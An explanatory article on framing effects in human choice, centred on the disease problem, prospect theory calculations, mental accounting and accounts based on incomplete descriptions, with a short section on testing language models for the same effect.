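# Framing effects in human decisions and in instruction-tuned language models

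## What a framing effect is

A framing effect is a systematic difference in choices or judgments when the same outcomes are described differently. Each description is a frame. The effect interests psychologists and economists because most theories of rational choice assume that wording makes no difference if the outcomes are the same. Language models now answer questions in ordinary prose, so the same experiments can test whether wording affects their choices too.

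The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak of an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 students read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as lives lost. Many authors call this the Asian disease problem, after a phrase in the cover story, or the disease problem.

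| | Gain wording | Chose it | Loss wording | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure program | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The students filled in short questionnaires in a classroom, with nothing at stake. But Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

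### Why the two versions are one problem

The cover story puts 600 people at risk. If 200 of them live, the other 400 die, so the two sure programs have the same result. The two gambles are also equivalent, because a one-in-three chance of saving everybody is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody is a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The sure programs match only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, since that sentence doesn't state what happens to the other 400.

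There is also an equality inside each version. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure program. It is easy to mistake this for the equivalence that matters. People can have perfectly good reasons to prefer a certain 200 to a gamble that averages 200, or the other way round, and expected utility theory (the standard model of rational choice under risk) allows either preference, as Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. Write *u*(*n*) for the value that a person places on *n* survivors. That person should take the sure program if

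*u*(200) > 1/3 *u*(600) + 2/3 *u*(0)

and the gamble if the inequality runs the other way. The loss wording leads to the very same inequality, because 400 deaths out of 600 means 200 survivors. So a person may favor the sure program in both versions or the gamble in both. No way of valuing survivors makes the sure program better in one version and worse in the other. Someone exactly indifferent could answer either way, but a crowd of indifferent people would have no reason to lean heavily towards the sure program in one version and heavily towards the gamble in the other.

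A framing effect is a violation of description invariance. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states this principle as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". If a person would, on reflection, accept two descriptions as versions of one problem, that person should make the same choice under both, even without reflecting. Tversky and Kahneman thought the requirement so basic that theorists usually build it into their notation and never state it as an axiom. For example, a theory that represents an option as a list of amounts and probabilities cannot record whether an amount was described as "saved" or "lost". Their 1981 paper compares frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where a change of viewpoint should not change which of two mountains looks taller. Researchers disagree about whether a rational person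 must always obey the principle, and Kühberger, for one, thinks the usual verdict of irrationality is wrong.

### The framing gap

For a choice between a sure option and a gamble, one number gives the size of the effect:

framing gap = (% choosing the sure option under gain wording) − (% choosing the sure option under loss wording)

In the original disease problem, the gap is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means the wording made no net difference, and a negative gap means it shifted choices in the opposite direction from usual.

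Different students read the two versions, so no individual student gave inconsistent answers. But the gap lets us estimate the minimum number of people whose choice would change with the wording. If the two groups were alike, at most 22 people in every 100 would choose the sure program under both wordings, so at least 50 of the 72 who choose it under gain wording would switch to the gamble under loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman also showed both versions to the same people on several occasions and discussed their answers with them. Many still wanted the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other, though they wished their answers were consistent.

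Replications and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) have confirmed the effect but found a gap smaller than fifty points, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021).

A gap of zero is weak evidence of careful thought. A respondent that always takes the sure option has a gap of 100 − 100 = 0, and one that answers at random has a gap of 50 − 50 = 0. This problem matters more for machines than for people. Any gap is hard to interpret without the two percentages behind it.

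### Risky choices, attributes and goals

Framing experiments differ widely in what they ask people to do. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) attributed the mixed results in the literature to these differences. They argued that researchers had used different working definitions of framing and so had studied different psychological processes. They sorted the experiments into three types.

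Risky-choice framing describes a choice between a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses, which affects how willing people are to take the gamble. The disease problem is the standard example.

Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms, which affects how people evaluate that thing. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, describes an experiment in which people rated beef described as "75% lean" higher than beef described as "25% fat". The framing gap does not apply here because there is no sure option to choose, so the natural measure is the difference between the average ratings.

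Goal framing affects how persuasive a message is. The message urges people to do something by describing either the advantages of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it. A road-safety campaign might tell drivers that wearing a seatbelt improves their chance of surviving a crash, or that not wearing one reduces that chance. The two messages are equivalent only if the advantage and the disadvantage are the same fact, which a campaign writer can easily forget. The evidence for goal framing is also poor. Kühberger cites several meta-analyses that report very small and mostly insignificant effects.

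Some well-known experiments fit the scheme awkwardly. Tversky and Kahneman discuss a study by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group of 247 read survival figures: 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, and all 100 live through radiation. Another group of 336 read the same figures as deaths, 10 for surgery and none for radiation. Both groups also saw one-year and five-year figures, and surgery had the better five-year survival. The share choosing radiation rose from 18% with survival figures to 44% with mortality figures, a framing effect of 26 percentage points. As in the disease problem, the choice involves risk, but here neither option is a sure thing, and each description is a rate, as in the beef experiment.

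### Changed outcomes and suggested answers

The reflection effect is the reversal of people's attitude to risk when real losses replace real gains. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) named it in *Prospect Theory*, which introduced their theory that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The reflection effect looks so much like a framing effect that specialists have confused the two in print. Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected one such mistake in an article on errors of judgment.

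The same paper contains one pair of problems that shows the reflection effect and another that shows a framing effect, so comparing the pairs is a good way to learn the difference. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and the median family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Starting bonus | Sure option | Gamble | Final change with the sure option | Final change with the gamble | Chose the sure option |
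|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gain 3,000 | 80% chance to gain 4,000 | +3,000 | +4,000 or 0 | 80% |
| None | Lose 3,000 | 80% chance to lose 4,000 | −3,000 | −4,000 or 0 | 8% |
| 1,000 | Gain 500 | 50% chance to gain 1,000 | +1,500 | +2,000 or +1,000 | 84% |
| 2,000 | Lose 500 | 50% chance to lose 1,000 | +1,500 | +2,000 or +1,000 | 31% |

The two problems without a bonus have different outcomes, since the sure option leaves a person 3,000 richer in one and 3,000 poorer in the other. Description invariance therefore does not require anyone to treat them alike. The 72-point difference between 80 and 8 is the size of a reflection effect, and it would be a mistake to report it as a framing gap.

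With the bonuses included, both sure options end at 1,500 (1,000 + 500 and 2,000 − 500), and both gambles end at 2,000 or 1,000 with even chances. The 53-point fall from 84% to 31% is therefore a framing effect. One can object that losing 500 out of a gift of 2,000 is a different event from gaining 500 on top of a gift of 1,000, even if the final sums are equal. That objection does not apply to the disease problem, where nobody receives anything first and only the labels change.

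Kahneman and Tversky remarked that choices in the bonus problems conform to the reflection effect, which may be part of why the terms get confused. In both pairs of problems, people go from caution to risk-taking, so telling the effects apart requires working out the outcomes. The distinction is useful in research. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference* (Kühberger et al., 1999) pooled experiments modeled on the disease problem and treated framing and reflection as separate factors. The framing condition explained more of the variation in people's choices than the probabilities or the payoffs did.

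A leading question is a different kind of manipulation. Loftus and Palmer (1974) define it as a question whose form or content suggests the desired answer to a witness or leads the witness to it. They showed people films of traffic accidents, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. Loftus (1975) later summarized the result: the "smashed" question consistently drew higher speed estimates than versions with milder verbs. People often cite this experiment as evidence of framing, but it is only framing in a loose sense because the two questions are not equivalent. A witness could agree that the cars hit each other but deny that they smashed into each other, whereas anyone who accepts that exactly 200 of the 600 survive must also accept that 400 die.

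Adding a hint about the expected answer turns the disease problem into a leading question. Suppose both versions describe the programs in terms of lives saved, but one ends with "Most doctors would choose the sure program. Do you agree?" Only the hint differs, so a shift in the answers would show deference to the hint. Researchers who study language models usually call this deference sycophancy, and a study of it can be sound without providing evidence about framing.

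The word "framing" adds to the confusion. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, concede that it has no single good definition, and their review includes messages that differ in content. Kühberger separates equivalency framing, in which the descriptions are equivalent, from emphasis framing, which draws attention to different aspects of an issue. For example, a newspaper that presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act gives its readers different considerations from one that presents it as a problem of government spending. Emphasis framing is studied much more often. By one count that Kühberger cites, about 60% of 380 papers on framing published between 1997 and 2007 used emphasis framing and only about 20% used equivalency framing, so most of them did not test description invariance.

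A reader can check whether an experiment measures framing in the strict sense by listing every option's possible outcomes and their probabilities in each version. If the lists differ between versions, the experiment measures something else. If they match, the reader still has to check whether one version contains a fact or hint that the other lacks.

### The question for language models

Language models go through several stages of training, and wording could have a different influence at each.

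A base model is a neural network that developers have trained only to predict which words are likely to come next in a passage. Given the disease problem, it may continue with a choice, another exam question or a paragraph of commentary, since any of these could follow in a real document. Researchers can still get a choice from it by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next word.

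Instruction tuning trains a base model further on examples of instructions and good responses. The tuned model normally answers the disease problem by picking a program.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network to predict those preferences, then adjust the model so that its responses score higher on that network. This procedure does not directly train for description invariance. It might weaken a framing effect if raters reward careful reasoning, or strengthen one if raters like answers that echo the tone of the question. Developers often apply both kinds of training before releasing a model, in which case comparing the released model with its base measures their joint effect.

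A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, often on mathematics or programming tasks where a computer can check the result. A conversational model is an instruction-tuned model that answers without such a chain of reasoning.

Whether tuning shrinks the framing gap and whether it brings the gap near zero are separate questions. Suppose a base model has a gap of 40 points and its tuned version has a gap of 20. Tuning has halved the effect, but a good deal of it remains. Now suppose the base model has a gap of 3 points and the tuned version has a gap of 5. Tuning has not shrunk the gap, although both gaps are close to zero, perhaps because the base model mostly picks "A" whatever the options say. Testing whether tuning shrinks the gap requires giving the same pair of wordings to a base model and its tuned version. Experiments on tuned models alone can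 show only how close to zero the gap is.

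## How reference points change a choice

The best-known explanation of the disease problem is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters. In both versions, a person first edits the problem, forming a picture of the options and of what would count as a gain or a loss, and then evaluates the edited options and chooses the one with the highest value. Wording affects the editing phase, but whether it changes the choice depends on the values calculated in the evaluation phase.

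### Editing a problem into gains and losses

Economists who use expected utility theory usually base utility on a person's total wealth. In prospect theory, people instead value changes from a reference point, a neutral state with a value of zero. An employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and receives $800 may therefore feel a loss of $200, despite being $800 richer.

The two versions of the disease problem suggest different reference points. A reader of "200 people will be saved" can compare that outcome with all 600 dying, the result if nobody acts, and see a gain of 200 lives. A reader of "400 people will die" can compare the same outcome with the present, when all 600 are alive, and see a loss of 400.

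This shift would make no difference if people valued every life equally and took probabilities at face value, because the sure program and the gamble would then be equally attractive in both versions. More generally, Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that framing could not change the order of anyone's preferences if values and decision weights were both linear. So the theory also needs at least one of them to be nonlinear.

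### Values and decision weights

The value function gives the subjective value of a gain or loss. It is concave for gains, which means that each further dollar adds less than the one before: the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. It is convex for losses, so each further dollar lost also hurts less than the one before. And it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property that Tversky and Kahneman call loss aversion. Their formulas, in which ^ marks a power, are:

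*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain

*v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β for a loss

Values of α and β below 1 produce the flattening, and a λ above 1 makes a loss count more than a gain of the same size.

In expected utility theory, people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability. In prospect theory, they multiply its value by a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, a separate parameter δ replaces γ. A certain outcome has a weight of 1 and an impossible one has a weight of 0, but in between, the weights differ from the probabilities. An option that yields *x* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is worth *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*). In the 1992 version, options with several outcomes need a more complicated rule, because each outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others. The calculations below don't need that rule.

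To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer series then narrowed down the sure amount the student considered as good as the gamble. For a 5% chance to win $100, the median amount was $14, well above the $5 the gamble pays on average. For a 50% chance it was $36, and for a 95% chance it was $78, both well below the average payouts of $50 and $95. In other questions, which measured loss aversion, students wanted an even chance of winning about $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100.

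The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. Putting the last two into the weighting formula gives these weights:

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1/3 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. For gains, the switch comes at a probability just above one in three. In the experiment, when the probability was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly avoided risk with gains and mostly took risks to avoid losses. When it was 10% or less, most of them took risks for gains and avoided risk with losses, as people do when they buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

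Tversky and Kahneman trusted the shapes of the curves more than the fitted numbers, because fitting a formula tests the formula and the theory together. Their 25 students chose between sums of money, so applying the numbers to a choice about 600 lives is an extrapolation.

### The disease problem in numbers

Subject to that caution, the value of 600 before any loss aversion is 600^0.88 = 278.5, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

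| | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 0.336 × 278.5 = 93.6 |
| Loss wording, before loss aversion | 400^0.88 = 194.9 | 0.564 × 278.5 = 157.0 |
| Loss wording, multiplied by −2.25 | −439 | −353 |

Under gain wording, the sure program scores higher than the gamble. Under loss wording, the gamble scores higher, at −353 against −439 for the sure program. Measured from the gain reference point, the gamble is worth about as much as saving 174 people for certain, which is worse than the 200 the sure program saves. Measured from the loss reference point, the gamble is about as bad as 313 certain deaths, which is better than the 400 under the sure program.

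This reversal comes from the curvature of the value function and from the decision weights, not from loss aversion. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss version and does not appear in the gain version, so changing it to 1 or 10 would leave both choices the same.

The preference for the sure gain depends almost entirely on curvature, while most of the preference for the risky loss comes from underweighting the two-in-three chance of the larger loss. With a curved value function and the true probabilities, the gamble would score 92.8 in the gain frame, against 105.9 for the sure option. In the loss frame, where a lower score is better, it would score 185.6 against 194.9. Curvature alone is therefore enough to reverse the choice, though the margin for losses is small. With the decision weights and a straight value function, the gamble would score about 202 against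 200 for gains, practically a tie, and 338 against 400 for losses.

The result for gains is therefore more fragile than the result for losses. If the weights stay as estimated, an exponent of 0.993 or higher for gains switches the preference to the gamble, whereas the exponent for losses would have to exceed about 1.41 to reverse the preference. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues in which 14% of the estimates for gains and 24% of those for losses put the exponent at 1 or more. The assumed curvature is thus common but far from universal. Anyone whose value function for gains is straight needs some other reason to prefer the sure program.

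The formulas also imply that the reversal should disappear at extreme probabilities. Suppose the gamble had a 5% chance of saving all 600 people, and the sure program saved 30. People would overweight the 5% chance under gain wording and underweight the 95% chance of 600 deaths under loss wording, so they would prefer the gamble in both versions. If the gamble had a 95% chance of saving everyone and the sure program saved 570, they would prefer the sure program in both versions. A framing gap of about the same size at all probabilities would count against this explanation.

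The calculation predicts which option a person with median parameters would prefer, but not the 72% and 22% that Tversky and Kahneman observed. Predicting percentages requires a further rule that converts a difference in scores into a probability of choosing an option. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses such a rule to fit the theory to language models.

Loss aversion matters when one description presents a difference as a loss and the other presents it as a gain. For example, a shop that charges more for credit cards than for cash can call the difference a card surcharge or a cash discount without changing either price. A customer who sees the cash price as normal feels the surcharge as a loss, while one who sees the card price as normal only gives up a gain by paying with a card. Tversky and Kahneman, citing the economist Richard Thaler, report that the credit-card industry asked for the word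 "discount".

### Same wealth, different starting points

Changing the reference point while holding final wealth fixed tests its effect directly. The 1979 experiment did this with a bonus of 1,000 or 2,000 Israeli pounds, and the share taking the sure option fell from 84% with the smaller bonus to 31% with the larger. Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar pair in dollars for their 1986 paper. They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance to gain $200 or nothing. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance to lose $200 or nothing. Counting the starting money, both groups chose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300. In the gain version 72% took the sure option, compared with 36% in the loss version, a framing gap of 36 points.

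This problem tests how people code outcomes as gains or losses. Someone who added the bonus to the options would see that the two versions are the same and choose the same option in both. Most people instead chose as if they had absorbed the bonus into their reference point and considered only what came next, and the 1992 estimates predict the choice correctly in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman also found that changing people's initial wealth by $200 had little or no effect on their choices, but moving the reference point by the same amount had a large effect.

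The two versions are equivalent in final wealth, though the earlier objection about gifts of different sizes also applies to the dollar pair. The result held up well in a preregistered replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, where 84% made the cautious choice in the gain version. The paper gives 56% for the loss version, which fits its test statistic only if 56% is the share who gambled. The share making the cautious choice would then differ by about 40 points between the two versions, slightly more than in the original.

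### Which outcomes people count together

Editing also determines which outcomes a person adds up before judging them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to read two decisions together and then make both.

| | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Gain $240 | 25% chance to gain $1,000 | 84% |
| Second decision | Lose $750 | 75% chance to lose $1,000 | 13% |

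Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

Most people still made the mistake when real money was at stake. Another 126 people faced the same decisions with the amounts divided by 50, knowing that one in ten of them would play for real, and 60% chose the inferior pair.

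This experiment tests whether people combine decisions during editing. Evidently they don't, even when the instructions encourage it. The separate decisions allow four combinations, while the totals show only two. This difference doesn't justify the most common choice, because the better pair was available in both presentations and nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to reject it. Wording doesn't explain the choice either, because no gain is reworded as a loss, or loss as a gain, before the outcomes are added together.

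The evaluation step fits this experiment less well. With the 1992 estimates, the gamble in the first decision scores 127 and the sure $240 scores 124, so the model predicts a slight preference for the gamble, but only 16% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman had attributed the majority's caution partly to the low weight people give moderate probabilities, but their later estimates give a 25% chance a weight of 0.29, more than its actual probability. The median graduate student in 1992 valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25, its expected value. One set of parameters evidently does not fit all groups and amounts.

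People can also overlook a better option within a single decision. Tversky and Kahneman offered two lotteries that paid according to the color of a marble drawn from a box. In the long version, one lottery paid at least as much as the other for each of five colors, and all 88 respondents chose it. The short version merged colors that paid the same amount, which left the better lottery with one winning color and two losing ones, and the worse lottery with two winning colors and one losing. Of the 124 people who saw this version, 58% chose the worse lottery. Both groups knew that one in ten of them would play for money. The two versions were equivalent, since merging the colors didn't change the prizes or their total probabilities, but the short version made it harder to notice during editing that one lottery was better.

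The revised theory explains this result less well than the original did. In the 1979 version, several small probabilities can together receive more weight than their sum, which helps explain why splitting or merging colors changes the appeal of a lottery. Many economists disliked the implication that people could prefer an option that was plainly worse. The 1992 rule for weights removes that implication but, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge, it can no longer explain why people do choose the worse option when it is hard to see that it is worse.

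In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman used two problems about a theater ticket to illustrate what they called psychological accounts, the groups of gains and costs that people judge as a unit. In one, 183 people imagined arriving at a theater to buy a $10 ticket and finding that they had lost a $10 bill. In the other, 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it. In the first group, 88% were willing to pay $10 to see the play, compared with 46% in the second. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people who lost the ticket count both tickets as part of the cost of the play, which comes to $20, while people who lost the bill don't count it toward the play.

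In the other problem, people imagined they were about to buy a jacket and a calculator for a total of $140, and learned that the calculator was $5 cheaper at a branch 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% of 93 people said they would make the trip, compared with 29% of 88 when the prices were swapped. A person who weighed only the $5 saving against the drive would give the same answer in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people compare the saving with the price of the calculator, and that the curvature of the value function makes $5 seem larger relative to $15 than to $125.

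The curvature of the value function predicts the right direction, but it may be too weak to explain the size of the difference. With an exponent of 0.88, the step from $15 down to $10 is worth only about 1.3 times the step from $125 down to $120. Still, real markets show evidence of the same habit. Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser, whom Tversky and Kahneman cite, compared what different shops charged for the same product and found that when one product's average price was twice another's, its prices varied about 1.86 times as much. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on any purchase, the spread should be about the same for cheap and expensive goods.

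The two versions of each shopping problem give the options matching financial consequences but describe different events. A person loses a ticket in one version and a bill in the other, or buys a cheap calculator in one and an expensive one in the other. The problems are therefore not framing experiments in the strict sense, and they are better evidence about how people group costs than about whether people violate description invariance.

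The ticket and calculator problems have also replicated less well than the bonus problems. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* found that 90% of participants would buy a ticket after losing the bill and 77% would after losing the ticket, a difference of 13 points compared with the original 42. For the calculator, 11% would make the trip to save $5 on $15 and 7% would to save $5 on $125, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Five dollars buys far less than it did in 1981, and when nearly everyone refuses the trip in both versions, a difference is hard to detect. The failed calculator replication is therefore weak evidence against the original explanation, though it shows that the old percentages no longer describe what people would do.

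### Certainty, real and apparent

Other experiments test the decision weights. The economist Maurice Allais discovered the certainty effect, which is that reducing the probability of an outcome by a given factor matters more when the outcome was initially certain. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with three groups, and one person in ten in each group would actually play. They settled each gamble by drawing a ball from a bag and paid the winners immediately.

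| Set-up | People | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 77 | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| One stage, chances divided by four | 81 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |
| Two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second | 85 | $30 for certain in the second stage | 80% chance of $45 in the second stage | 74% |

Consider a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and a second choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four, which cannot reverse a preference in expected utility theory. The preference does reverse under prospect theory's 1992 probability weights. The theory's value function makes $30 worth 0.70 times as much as $45. An 80% chance has only 0.61 times the weight of certainty, which is less than 0.70, so the sure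 $30 is preferred in the first choice. A 20% chance has 0.90 times the weight of a 25% chance, which is more than 0.70, so the chance of $45 is preferred in the second. This reversal is not a framing effect, because the two choices differ in their actual probabilities.

In the two-stage game, a quarter of the players reach the second stage, and everyone must choose before knowing whether they will. The safer option therefore gives a 25% chance of $30 and the riskier one a 20% chance of $45, the same gambles as in the middle row. Yet 74% of people chose the safer option in the two-stage game, compared with 42% in the middle row. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect. In their explanation, people cancel the first stage during editing, since failing there brings nothing whatever they chose, and then treat the $30 as certain.

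Framing also affected experts. For the 1986 paper, 72 physicians chose between two treatments for a tumor, one with better odds of survival and the other with a longer life expectancy. Of these physicians, 32% preferred the safer treatment when it was described as offering a 25% chance of survival, against 20% for the other. The share was 68% when the same odds were described as a 25% chance that the tumor was treatable, with certain survival under the safer treatment if it was.

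The effect could matter to anyone who sells protection. In unpublished work that Tversky and Kahneman describe, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people about a vaccine that cuts the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely strains with identical symptoms.

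### What sets the reference point

All these explanations start from a reference point that the theory does not specify. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that it is usually the state a person has adapted to, but that social norms, expectations and even unrealistic aspirations can also set it. In their example, a bettor who has lost $140 at the racetrack is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If the reference point is the present moment, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. If it is the start of the day, the bet offers a chance to break even or a loss that grows from $140 to $150. The second view encourages the bet, and long shots are most popular in the last race. But no wording led the bettor to either view, and the theory could have explained a reluctance to bet just as easily by assuming the first.

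Sometimes a convention supplies the reference point. In a classroom exercise that Tversky and Kahneman recount, the economist Thomas Schelling told students that a tax table could treat either the childless family or the family with two children as the normal case. The tax difference between them is then either an exemption for having children or a premium for having none. His students opposed giving rich parents a larger exemption than poor parents, but they wanted the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless poor. These opinions contradict each other because the exemption and the premium are the same difference in tax.

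Reference points also affect how people judge pay. In telephone interviews by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 62% of people judged a company unfair for cutting wages by 7% when there was no inflation, but only 22% did when it raised wages by 5% during 12% inflation. People seem to use last year's wage in dollars as the reference point, although its buying power would be just as sensible. The two cases aren't strictly equivalent, since real wages fall by 7% in the first and about 6% in the second, but that difference can hardly explain the 40-point gap.

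Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that they had not provided a formal theory of framing, and in 1992 that none was available. This matters for the disease problem because the reversal in the worked example assumes that readers of the two versions use different reference points. A reader whose reference point is 600 deaths in both versions should choose the sure program both times, and one whose reference point is no deaths should choose the gamble both times. Neither would show a framing effect, even with a value function of the standard shape. Most of the evidence that the words "saved" and "die" move the reference point comes from the same choices the theory is supposed to explain.

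Measuring people's reference points independently would help, as would testing wordings that keep "saved" and "die" but change something else. For example, the original sentence "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 people, so a new version could. In prospect theory as Tversky and Kahneman apply it, readers infer those 400 deaths, and leaving them out has no effect of its own.

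## How incomplete descriptions produce the effect

The disease problem describes both possible outcomes of the gamble but only part of the sure program's result. One version states only how many people the sure program would save, and the other states only how many would die, so the two versions differ in the information they give as well as in their wording.

Under prospect theory, completing the sure option's description should make no difference. Nor should mentioning the gamble's two-in-three chance that nobody is saved, because, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) points out, an outcome of zero adds no value in the theory. But Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared in experiments when researchers completed the sure option's description, and also when they left that description alone and deleted the gamble's zero outcome. Other additions and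 deletions enlarged or reversed the effect.

Psychologists have proposed three explanations, which differ over what readers take from an incomplete description.

### "Some saved" and "none saved"

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna and Brainerd proposed in 1991, holds that people remember both the exact wording of a problem and its gist, and prefer to decide by the simplest gist that distinguishes the options. In the disease problem, the gist leaves out the numbers, so "200 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or none will". Both options include saving some people, but the gamble might save none, which counts against it. Under loss wording, the sure program becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or none will". The possibility that no one dies then counts in the gamble's favor.

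The theory treats the difference between something and nothing as a difference in kind. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* applies the same idea to the Allais paradox. Suppose people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Only the gamble can leave them with nothing, so they avoid it. If an 89% chance of nothing replaces the 89% chance of $1 million in both options, both can leave them with nothing, so they no longer have this reason to choose the safer option.

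The predictions for the disease problem follow from the same comparisons. Deleting the gamble's zero outcome leaves "some saved" against "some saved" under gain wording and "some die" against "some die" under loss wording, so the framing effect should vanish. Deleting the nonzero outcome leaves only the contrast between "some" and "none", so the effect should grow. Under gain wording, completing the sure option adds "some not saved", which looks worse than the gamble's "some saved" and cancels the advantage of "some saved" over "none saved". The comparisons cancel in a similar way under loss wording, so complete descriptions should produce no effect.

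The theory is less definite about negations. Its published versions don't settle whether people prefer "some will not be saved" to "none will be saved", and its predictions for several variants of the problem depend on the answer.

### Good, bad and mixed descriptions

Tombu and Mandel (2015) proposed the explicated valence account in *When Does Framing Influence Preferences, Risk Perceptions, and Risk Attitudes?* It classifies each option as positive, negative or mixed, based only on the outcomes its description states. The sure program is positive under gain wording and negative under loss wording, while the gamble is mixed under both. People prefer a positive description to a mixed one and a mixed description to a negative one. These preferences produce the usual framing effect without any special attitude to risk.

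An experiment by Kühberger and Gradl fits this account well. People evaluated each option in isolation, and the wording changed how they evaluated the sure option but had little effect on how they evaluated the gamble. Under prospect theory, both evaluations should change, since the wording also changes the gamble from a prospect of gains to one of losses.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned the account into arithmetic. They scored a description +1 if it mentions only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. Then:

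preference for the gamble = valence of the gamble − valence of the sure option

predicted framing effect = (preference under loss wording − preference under gain wording) / 2

In the standard problem, the preference for the gamble is 0 − 1 = −1 under gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 under loss wording. The predicted effect is therefore 1, which is the unit for the other variants. With complete descriptions, every score is 0, so the predicted effect is also 0.

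The account also predicts that the effect can reverse. Suppose the gain version describes the sure program as "400 people will not be saved" and the loss version describes it as "200 people will not die". The gain version now contains only bad news about the sure program, and the loss version contains only good news. If the gamble is described completely, the predicted effect is −1.

### Reading 200 as "at least 200"

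A person with $50 can truthfully answer yes to "Do you have $20?" because "$20" here means at least $20. According to the lower-bounding hypothesis, which David Mandel has championed, many readers of the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will.

Under this reading, the two sure programs would have different outcomes. Suppose a reader takes "at least 200 saved" to suggest about 250 survivors, and "at least 400 die" to suggest about 450 deaths, and so 150 survivors. The complete description of the gamble still implies an average of 200 survivors. A reader who wants to save as many people as possible should then choose the sure program under gain wording, because 250 is more than 200, and the gamble under loss wording, because 200 is more than 150. This pattern would not violate description invariance,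 because the reader understands the two versions as describing different outcomes.

For the other variants, one can score an incomplete description +1 if adding "at least" improves the expected result and −1 if it worsens it. For example, "At least 400 people will not be saved" scores −1. Complete descriptions specify every outcome, so they score 0. These are the scores that DeKay and Dou gave to good, bad and mixed descriptions, so the simplest version of the lower-bounding hypothesis makes the same predictions as their model. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how people read the numbers.

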